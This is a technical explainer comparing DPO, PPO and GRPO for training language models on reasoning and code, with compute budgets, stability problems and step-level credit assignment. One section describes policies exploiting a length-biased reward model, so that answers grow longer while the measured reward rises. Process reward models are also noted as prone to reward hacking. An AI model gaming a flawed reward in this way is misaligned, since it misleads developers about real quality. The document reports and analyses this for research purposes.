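Training on fresh answers gave better accuracy than training on stored ones, but sampling them takes a lot of compute. The four main set-ups (offline DPO, online DPO, PPO and GRPO) also differ in how many models they hold in memory and how much computation each update takes.

### What each method holds and computes

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter. With 8 billion parameters, a model takes 128 GB to train and 16 GB if it is frozen. The table assumes that every model is this size and that a verifier marks the answers.

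| Memory in GB | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Copy that writes answers | – | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reference model | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Value model | – | – | 128 | – |
| Total | 144 | 160 | 288 | 160 |

A reward model would add another 16 GB to the online methods. The totals exclude working memory, which grows with the length of the answers. Offline DPO can drop the reference model during training, because the stored answers never change and the reference model can score them once beforehand. GRPO can drop it too if the developer removes the KL penalty, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

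The methods differ more in computation. Running a model with N parameters over one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and training on that token takes about 6N. Suppose the model writes eight answers of equal length to each prompt, and DPO trains on two of them while PPO and GRPO train on all eight. In multiples of N per token of answer length, the work per prompt is:

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
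|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing eight answers | – | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Scoring with the reference model | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Training the policy | 12 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Training the value model | – | – | 48 | – |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 128 | 80 |

By this count, writing the answers is only a fifth of GRPO's work.

### Why generating answers takes most of the time

Measuring time gives a very different result. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that rollouts take 50% to 80% of the time per update. Rollouts are slow because a model has to generate tokens one after another, whereas it can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once. For each new token, the processor must read all the weights from memory. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 16 GB of weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds. An answer of 10,000 tokens then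 takes at least 48 seconds, however little arithmetic each token needs. Generating many answers in parallel lets them share each read of the weights but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

The longest answer also holds up the rest. If sampling and training take turns, a batch is complete only when its slowest answer is, and most GPUs sit idle until then. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes the asynchronous alternative, in which one group of GPUs writes answers continuously while another trains on whichever answers are ready. The savings can be large:

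- In *MOLT* (2026), 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs took 68.6 hours with asynchronous training and 164.8 hours without it. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.8% and 48.9%.
- In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains agents on machine-learning tasks, the average time per update fell from 97 minutes to 51.

Semi-online DPO allows a simpler kind of overlap. If the sampling model changes only every 100 updates, all the answers for those updates come from the same weights, so any number of machines can generate them in parallel. With 64 problems per update, that makes 6,400 problems available between weight changes, compared with 64 in fully online training.

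Sampling remains a bottleneck when answers are long, even with asynchronous training. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote more than 10,000 tokens per rollout on average. Sampling used 87% of the combined energy of its DPO and RLVR stages, and the training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time. These two stages took about 97,000 GPU-hours, while the instruction-following model of the same size, which writes much shorter answers, needed about 7,000 for fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR combined.

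DPO appears to need far less compute than RL. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), a full search for the best DPO learning rate took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job. But Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed attempts used 97.1% of the GPU time spent on DPO and 91% to 93% of the time spent on RL, so the total was about 34 times the final run for DPO and 11 to 14 times for RL. Generating the stored answers used in DPO also takes compute. The Olmo team used another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on less powerful chips, to generate data for fine-tuning and DPO and to select prompts for RL.

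### A budget for one training run

In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 1,000 updates on 16 H100s, using 128 problems per update and eight sampled answers per problem. An update took 122 seconds, including 104 for sampling. At that rate, 1,000 updates take about 540 GPU-hours, close to the 528 they report for the whole run.

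The other rows below are estimates. They assume that online DPO requires a quarter of GRPO's remaining work, because it trains on two answers instead of eight, and that PPO's value model doubles GRPO's remaining work. Offline DPO samples eight answers to each of 17,000 problems once, then makes the same 1,000 updates. The assumed price is $2 per GPU-hour.

| Method | Sampling, GPU-hours | Everything else, GPU-hours | Total | Price |
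|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 60 | 20 | 80 | $160 |
| Online or semi-online DPO | 460 | 20 | 480 | $960 |
| GRPO | 460 | 80 | 540 | $1,080 |
| PPO | 460 | 160 | 620 | $1,240 |

Changing the loss from GRPO to online DPO saves 11% of the compute, while training on stored answers saves 85%. Sampling uses the most compute, so sampling fewer answers per prompt, as 2-GRPO does, would also help online DPO. Semi-online DPO uses as many GPU-hours as online DPO but can finish sooner, because more machines can share the sampling.

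### The cost of reaching a given accuracy

Using less compute per update doesn't help if training needs many more updates or never reaches the target accuracy. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO finished well below the online methods, so its low compute per update is irrelevant for targets above the accuracy it can reach.

DAPO's method of replacing groups without a contrast shows how the two measures can diverge. It has to sample extra answers, which makes each update more expensive. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *DAPO*, found that training reached the same accuracy in fewer updates and that the total time hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues compared runs with the same number of updates, where the extra sampling looks costly:

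| Training, 1,000 updates | GPU-hours | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 528 | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 905 | 39.8% |
| GRPO with a difficulty filter | 530 | 39.4% |
| DAPO with the filter instead of resampling | 530 | 40.3% |

The filter is a small network that learns during training to predict the model's success rate on each problem. It skips problems with a predicted rate below 20% or above 80%, so the model spends no time on them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the filter raised GRPO's score by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training problems. Online DPO could use the same filter, since a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no preference pair.

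In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) sample a few answers to every problem, then use the rest of the budget on the problems with the most evenly mixed results. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model needed up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts to reach a target accuracy in mathematics. They found that two smaller models made about 80% of their final improvement in the first pass through the MATH problems. In a five-pass run, the other four passes would therefore add only about 20% of the improvement while using most of the budget.

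Developers may still find the gains from a later RLVR stage worth the extra compute. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report that RLVR added 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning compared with DPO. But RLVR started from the DPO-trained model, so these figures measure the gain from adding a stage. They don't show what DPO on fresh answers would have achieved with the same compute budget.

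### Online DPO is not especially stable

Developers often choose DPO because they expect it to be stable and reinforcement learning to be fragile. Lanchantin and colleagues frequently saw DPO training diverge without warning. A larger value of one optimiser setting, Adam's epsilon, made this less common. Adam changes each weight by

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. If the gradient is steady, m and √v are about equal, and without ε the step would be η however small the gradient is. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 0.00001 still produces 99.9% of a full step. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the value they used for mathematics, it produces 9%, while a gradient of 0.01 still produces 99%.

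Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that when the gradient is nearly zero, a small epsilon in the Adam optimizer lets noise produce full-sized updates. This explanation fits DPO well, since its gradient shrinks as the model learns to favor the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one. A larger epsilon also slows learning, but a higher learning rate can offset this.

In online DPO on mathematics, answers could also shrink until accuracy fell. The risk was greater when the reference model stayed fixed and training moved fast. At the start, the model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, so the preferred answers tended to be short. Lanchantin and colleagues think the split between very short and very long answers contributed to the collapse. When the reference model followed the policy, answers gradually became longer instead.

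The safe interval between refreshes also depended on the task. Refreshing every 100 updates worked for mathematics but was too unstable for general instructions, where 100 updates covered the 1,000 prompts about three times.

Entropy collapsed under both losses in the online and semi-online mathematics runs. It did not appear to fall under offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on the training answers, which in that run came from the original model. They may therefore have missed a loss of variety in the trained model's own answers. Adding an entropy bonus to DPO's loss did not reliably prevent the collapse.

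Offline DPO avoids some of these risks because it trains on stored answers, so a bad update cannot spoil the data for the next one. DPO loses this protection when it samples answers online.

### What goes wrong in GRPO, and the repairs

Policy optimisation has failures of its own, and several come from details of GRPO that developers can change. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first got only 30% on AIME 2024 when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They then added one change after another:

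| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups without a contrast | 50% |

Each gain depends on the changes already in place, and the test has only 30 problems, so the table is a rough guide to which changes matter most. The final model exceeded DeepSeek's score with half as many training updates.

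**Length bias.** GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so it penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, and rewards each token more in a short right answer than in a long one. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.77, each token's share is −0.0077 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.00077 in one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising, growth that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, which made wrong answers much shorter. They also found the same length division in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it.

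DAPO divides GRPO's loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's length, so that tokens in long, repetitive answers are penalized as much as tokens in short ones. This raised the score in the table by only one point but made training steadier. Lanchantin and colleagues also found GRPO less stable when the loss was divided by each answer's length.

A verifier marks a cut-off answer wrong even if its reasoning was sound, which adds noise to the reward. Ignoring these answers removed that noise. The later version starts to penalise answers at 16,384 tokens, and the penalty rises linearly to a full point at 20,480.

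Clipping usually removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value at the start of a batch. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach that limit, but one with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Rare but useful steps therefore become common slowly, and entropy falls as common tokens take over. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, so a token that rose by the full amount in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because a looser one would let training push token probabilities to zero.

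Groups without a contrast between right and wrong answers become more common as the model starts to solve its training problems every time, so DAPO has to replace more of them. Larger groups also help, but they require generating more answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight answers gives 93% of the update of a very large group when the success rate is 50%, but only 54% when it is 5%. Reaching 95% of that update takes 11 answers at a 50% success rate and 69 at 5%.

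### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities because they add numbers in a different order and round them differently. As a result, even a run that appears fully online trains on answers from a slightly different model than the one being updated.

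*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect with VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard sampling program. With vLLM, the training reward began to fall after 280 updates, dropping from 0.57 to 0.26, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.75 and the AIME score reached 0.53. Since nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that small numerical differences can on their own cause training to collapse.

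That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A rounding error can change which sub-networks the token passes through, so the two programs sometimes produce very different results. Training can also fail in smaller models without experts. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact, but ended near zero with one of the two usual ways of handling the probabilities and fell to about 0.4 with the other.

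One remedy multiplies each token's update by k, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. This corrects the average but can give a few tokens enormous weight, so developers usually cap k. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cap should depend on the trainer's probability p. They write

k = p + (1 − p) · d

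where d measures the disagreement between the two programs and equals 1 when they agree. If d is 3, k is 2 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would affect the first token once d passed 3, but the second only once d passed 101, so it acts mainly on tokens about which the model is unsure. They therefore cap d itself, apart from an adjustment for rounding at very high p. This gave the best average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

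Other remedies reduce the disagreement at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists replaying the sampler's choice of experts during training and using a more precise 16-bit number format in both programs.

DPO's loss doesn't contain the sampler's probabilities, so online DPO needs no correction that uses them. It may still collapse, as plain REINFORCE did, even though REINFORCE has no probability ratio in its loss either.

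Asynchronous training widens the gap between the model that generates the answers and the model being trained, since the answers also come from older weights. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, doubling the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable. The smaller steps therefore offset some of the time saved by training asynchronously. Lowering the learning rate too little only delays the collapse. Among runs that collapsed, halving the rate led to about twice as many updates beforehand, so a long stretch of rising reward is poor evidence that a setting is safe.

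In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the instability to a few stale answers that dominate the update. Their method automatically lowers the learning rate when this happens, and training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old.

### Both losses exploit a flawed scorer

A stable run can also learn the wrong thing. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on general instructions, they used a reward model that tended to give higher scores to long answers. Answers generally grew longer during the online and semi-online runs.

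Both losses favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has 200 words and the other 400, and the reward model scores the longer one higher. GRPO gives the longer answer the larger advantage, and DPO treats it as the preferred answer in the pair. The model's next answers are longer, the reward model again scores the longest ones highest, and the process repeats. Stored pairs carry the same bias, but if their longest answer has 400 words, training never rewards an 800-word answer.

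The reward keeps rising while this happens, so it can't serve as a warning. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length. They also mention training a less biased reward model and adding a length penalty to the loss. Part of the improvement was probably real, because both online DPO and GRPO still beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after the benchmark's own length correction.

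## Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution. Steps 1 to 6 are sound, step 7 contains a mistake, and steps 8 to 10 follow correctly from the mistaken result. The verifier marks the whole answer wrong, which doesn't show where the mistake is. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome.

### How each method assigns blame

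Suppose also that the model solves this problem half the time. Its chance of success rises steadily from 50% to 70% by the end of step 6. After the mistake in step 7, the chance drops to 10% rather than zero because the model sometimes corrects the mistake. By the end of this attempt, it is zero. The table treats each step as one token and shows the factor by which each method multiplies the gradient of that step's log-probability.

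| | Each of steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Each of steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first update | −0.5β | −0.5β | −0.5β |
| GRPO, four of eight answers right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| PPO, accurate value model, λ = 0 | +0.03 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| PPO, accurate value model, λ = 1 | −0.50 to −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.10 to −0.03 |

DPO computes a single margin for the whole answer, and GRPO computes a single advantage, so both penalize the six correct steps as heavily as the mistake. PPO can single out the mistake in step 7, but only with a low λ and a value model that predicts well. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a value model is hard to train. It has to be accurate at every token even though the only reward comes at the end, and it starts out much less capable than a policy that can already solve many problems.

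If training keeps sampling fresh answers, the unfair penalties on sound steps average out, because those steps also appear in right answers, where training makes them more likely. With enough samples, the average update credits each step correctly. But eight long answers per problem is a small sample, and DPO on stored pairs never adds to its sample.

Developers can also train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Sullivan and Koller (2026) note in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that training one requires people to label individual steps, which is expensive, and that these models are especially prone to reward hacking. Much of the research has therefore tried to infer credit for each step from scores on final answers.

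### Estimating a step's value with rollouts

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran the foundational experiment for contrastive losses in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then asked how much more each model could learn from the same problems by training on its own answers.

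The value of a step, Q, is the share of continuations from that point that reach the right result. A step's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Qᵢ₋₁

Step 7 in the example has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. This number comes from sampling, while PPO with λ = 0 estimates it using a network's predictions.

For each problem, Setlur and colleagues collected eight wrong answers. From the end of every step, they let the model continue five times and gave the step a value of 1 if any continuation was right, and 0 otherwise. They treated the first step with the lowest value as the mistake. With one continuation per step, at least one of the six sound steps in the example would score 0 about 95% of the time, so the method would pick a sound step. With five, this happens only 6% of the time. But extra continuations also make the real mistake more likely to score 1. With five,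 it scores 0 in only 59% of cases, and otherwise the method picks a later step.

The preference pair then consists of a correct solution and the incorrect one cut off after the step identified as the mistake. Setlur and colleagues call training on these pairs per-step DPO, a method they took from work by Hwang and colleagues.

### Why per-step pairs amount to reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a particular kind of per-step pair has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises

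E[ Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) · exp(Aᵢ / β) ]

This is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, except that each step is weighted in proportion to exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage. The theorem requires both steps in a pair to follow the same opening, and the better step to be preferred with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives for their advantages.

The argument follows the derivation of DPO, but treats the problem and the opening steps as the prompt and the advantage A of the next step as the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each possible next step by exp(A/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Fine-tuning on the reference model's steps, each weighted by exp(A/β), has the same optimum, because a step that the reference model writes with probability p gets a share of the total weight proportional to p · exp(A/β).

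Suppose that after step 6 the model makes the mistake 25% of the time, which leaves a 10% chance of success. Otherwise it takes a sound step, which leaves a 90% chance. The mistake has an advantage of −0.6 and the sound step has an advantage of +0.2. With β = 0.3, the value used for GSM8K, the best policy makes the mistake 2.3% of the time.

The pairs in the main experiments fit the theorem only loosely. The right and wrong solutions don't share their first six steps, so DPO still lowers the probability of those steps in the wrong solution wherever the wording differs. Cutting the wrong solution short prevents this only for steps 8 to 10.

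### The eight-fold result

Setlur and colleagues measured how many synthetic problems plain fine-tuning on the stronger models' solutions would need to match each method. Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers matched plain fine-tuning on twice as many problems, and per-step DPO matched it on eight times as many. However, errors fall slowly as data grows. In their fits, the error rate was proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems, so eight times the data would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

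Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole right answers with whole wrong ones, did not improve on the fine-tuned model, even with β tuned, and got worse as the number of problems grew. Pairing the answers that differed most in wording helped somewhat but fell short of per-step DPO. Setlur and colleagues explain that training on a whole-answer pair makes every step of the right answer more likely, including irrelevant or mistaken ones, and every step of the wrong answer less likely, including sound ones. When they measured step values after training, per-step DPO improved them throughout the solution, while ordinary DPO improved them only at steps that didn't matter.

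The experiment did not test DPO with an added likelihood term, which Pang and colleagues used to get large gains from whole-answer pairs on GSM8K. The results therefore show that plain whole-answer DPO is a poor way to use wrong answers, but not that step-level pairs are the only remedy.

Solutions that reach the right answer can contain bad steps too. In one such solution to a GSM8K problem, the model doubled the price of a $100 wallet to $200 and never used the result. Fine-tuning on these solutions teaches the model such steps. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted more of them, the model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had written the originals. Adding preference pairs in which the rejected response was a solution with the right answer, cut off at a low-value step, further reduced errors on MATH at every dataset size.

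Rollouts can reveal a bad step only if it leads the model to a wrong answer. In a small path-finding task, per-step DPO worked well when training started from a lightly fine-tuned model but gave no benefit when it started from an over-trained one. The over-trained model had memorised the training answers, so the estimated value of its critical step was already high.

### Pairs that differ in a single step

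*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs that share their opening steps. The model solves problems step by step, and a verifier picks out the wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person then finds the first mistaken step in each. The model continues from the sound steps before it until some continuations reach the right result, and the first step of one of these becomes the preferred step. Training applies the DPO loss only to the preferred and mistaken steps. If the first mistake is in step 7 of 10, steps 1 to 6 become part of the prompt, so training doesn't penalise them, and steps 8 to 10 are dropped.

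The gains were real but small. With 5,000 pairs each, accuracy on MATH was:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| … then DPO | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| … then Step-DPO | 55.8% | 64.1% |

The smaller model scored 55.8% when trained on corrected steps sampled from the model itself, and 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote them. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the low probability that the model assigns to another model's wording.

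Later methods change how they find the step or how much it counts:

- Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), object that Step-DPO ignores every step but the first mistake and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a process reward model without such labels and use its scores to weight all the steps.
- Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), label steps by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching continuations of a solution.
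- *CPL* (2024) puts the estimated advantages into the loss, so that a pair counts for more when the choice between its two steps matters more.
- Step-Controlled DPO, as *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, generates mistakes from a chosen step onwards, so no one has to search for them.

GPT-4 looks for an incorrect step, while rollouts identify one from which the model rarely recovers. If a reasoning model writes "4 × 12 = 46, no, 48", the slip is incorrect but barely affects its chance of reaching the right answer. Rollouts therefore wouldn't flag it, which makes them better suited to models that check their own work.

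### Step credit already inside GRPO

A GRPO update sums the advantages of all the answers in a group, so steps that several answers share can get different credit from the other steps in those answers. Suppose four of eight answers are right, which gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Four of the eight open with exactly the same six steps. Three of those four reach the right result, and one makes a mistake at step 7. The shared steps receive 3 × (+1) + 1 × (−1) = +2, so training makes them more likely, while the mistaken step receives −1.

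Sullivan and Koller prove that, in general, GRPO's objective equals one in which a process reward model scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the answers that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group, as in DAPO.

How much this helps depends on how much text the answers share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six answers per problem, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, but even a few identical opening words counted as overlap. The proof also requires tokens to match exactly, and long answers have usually diverged before step 7. Overlap grew during training as the model's answers became less varied, so part of the improvement in step credit comes from this loss of variety.

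Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in this hidden scoring. The push on a shared stretch grows with the number of answers that contain it, so a common opening with below-average results loses a lot of probability even if the best answer in the group begins with it. Their variant, **λ-GRPO**, divides each token's loss by that number, which turns the +2 in the example into +0.5. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% with GRPO to 55.8% for a Qwen model trained without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. For a small Llama model, it rose by 1.6 points without the penalty and fell slightly with it. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO without the penalty had lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 51.8% before training to 48.4%.

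**GRPO-λ**, the method of Parthasarathi and colleagues, is unrelated despite the name. They rewrite PPO's update as

Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log πₜ = Σₜ δₜ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ ∇ log πₜ₋ₗ

Each change in predicted value, δₜ, updates the current token and the tokens before it, with less effect on tokens further back. GRPO has no value model to supply δₜ, so the version adapted for it uses the answer's group advantage instead. Averaged over five benchmarks, the adapted version beat GRPO by 1.2 to 5.8 points on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, though training was less stable.

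The gain probably doesn't come from better identification of the wrong step. The group advantage is the same at every token, so the formula weights tokens by position, not by whether they contain a mistake. If each step in the example has 100 tokens and λ = 0.99, step 7 gets 3% less weight than step 1 at the first update, and step 10 gets about 60% less. The method also limits negative advantages to −0.1, which weakens the penalty on wrong answers as a whole.

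An RL method can also estimate step values directly. VinePPO does this by sampling several continuations from intermediate points during training, which Parthasarathi and colleagues say requires far more compute.

### Whether step-level pairs are still cheaper

Step-DPO performed about as well as GRPO in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026). Xiong, Payani and Fekri fine-tuned three models on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained each with DPO, Step-DPO or GRPO on the same problems. For DPO and Step-DPO, they sampled new answers in each of four rounds. The comparison uses average accuracy across two mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one logic-puzzle benchmark.

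| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

Whole-answer DPO trailed Step-DPO most on AIME 2024, by 10 to 12.5 points. Because of memory limits, Xiong and colleagues capped GRPO's answers at 4,096 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the other two methods, so GRPO might have done better with a higher cap.

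The three methods used the same problems, but not the same amount of sampling. For ten-step answers, finding the steps costs roughly this much:

| Method | How it finds the step | Extra sampling per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues | GPT-4 or a person | About 0.6 of an answer per mistake |
| Step-DPO, Xiong and colleagues | 8 rollouts from each of 8 candidate steps | About 29 answers |
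| Per-step DPO, Setlur and colleagues | 5 rollouts from every step of 8 wrong answers | About 180 answers |

With 17,000 problems, the GRPO run budgeted in the previous section would sample about 60 answers per problem in total. Labelling steps as Setlur and colleagues did would take about three times as much sampling as that, and training on the pairs would be additional.

Xiong and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate the rollouts for the easier benchmarks, after finding that it judged steps about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model. Based on their published settings, Step-DPO sampled the equivalent of about 350,000 answers and GRPO about 157,000. Allowing for the smaller model, the two methods used about the same amount of compute for sampling with Llama-3.1-8B, but Step-DPO needed about twice as much sampling with the 1.5-billion-parameter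 model.

Step-level pairs therefore lose most of DPO's compute savings over RL when rollouts supply the labels. Developers can still generate all the rollouts in parallel from a fixed model and reuse the stored pairs in several training runs, at least until the model's mistakes change. The pairs still clearly take less compute than RL when another model can find the mistake in one reading, as GPT-4 did for Lai and colleagues, but that model must be reliable on problems the trained model gets wrong.

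## Results on code, tool use, agents and self-correction

The claim that DPO fails on hard tasks comes largely from programming experiments that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, alongside their theorem about the policies that DPO and PPO can reach. They trained Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models, on APPS and CodeContests, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

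### The experiments behind the claim

The CodeContests experiment used the 34-billion-parameter model. Each trained version wrote 1,000 Python programs per problem. The researchers ran these on the public tests in the problem description, then submitted ten of them to the hidden tests.

| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 0.0% |
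| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass over the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets. The PPO model beat the previous best result, 16.4%, from DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. It solved about 12 more of the 165 test problems than the supervised model did.

Results on APPS were less dramatic and depended on model size. The table gives pass@5 for introductory, interview-level and competition problems.

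| Code Llama | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

PPO did not beat supervised training at 7 billion parameters, but it did with larger models, and its lead grew with model size. Iterative DPO never improved on the supervised model, though at 13 billion parameters it scored less than a point lower at every level.

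PPO also needed a good deal of tuning to get there. Xu and colleagues began with a plain version and added three changes in turn, again with the 34-billion-parameter model:

| Training | APPS, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 / 2.4 / 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| … with normalised advantages | 38.1 / 11.4 / 4.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
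| … and larger batches | 42.3 / 14.6 / 7.5% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| … and a moving reference model | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

Plain PPO hurt performance on APPS far more than iterative DPO did. That result alone would have made PPO look like the method that fails on code. On CodeContests, plain PPO improved the model's results with ten attempts but worsened them with 1,000, which suggests a loss of variety. The last change to PPO lets the reference model slowly follow the policy. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference keeps the model too close to the supervised one, which hurts most on difficult tasks.

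### What differed besides the loss

On CodeContests, DPO trained on right and wrong programs that came with the dataset, while PPO trained on programs the model had just written. The experiment therefore changed both the loss and the source of the programs. The squeezing effect could explain DPO's meaningless output, since the model would probably almost never have written many of the dataset's wrong programs itself.

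Another test by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS with two reference models, the pretrained Code Llama and the supervised version, which was closer to the preference data.

| Reference model | DPO, average pass@5 | PPO, average pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| Supervised | 12.8% | 15.1% |

So DPO's collapse depended on how far the reference model was from the data. With the closer reference, DPO scored about the same as the supervised model did without DPO.

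Iterative DPO on APPS trained only partly on the model's own programs. The base model wrote five programs per problem, and each was marked by running the tests. When all five failed, a solution from the dataset became the preferred answer. This was probably common in training, since the 34-billion-parameter supervised model fails all five attempts on about 85% of the test problems. In such a pair, the two programs differ in authorship as well as correctness, so DPO can reduce its loss by learning to tell the two styles apart. Dataset solutions were also substituted on exactly the problems where the model most needed to learn about correctness.

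The two methods also got different amounts of training. DPO ran for one pass because its performance deteriorated. PPO ran for 16, with new programs each time, and Xu and colleagues chose its best checkpoint using validation problems. They tried several batch sizes and values of β for DPO, but did not add the likelihood term that helped DPO in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

The 2024 result is good evidence that plain DPO on programs that were stored or taken from elsewhere is a bad way to train a programming model, but much weaker evidence against the contrastive loss itself. The closest test of the loss is the semi-online DPO experiment in mathematics, where DPO matched GRPO once the answers it trained on were recent.

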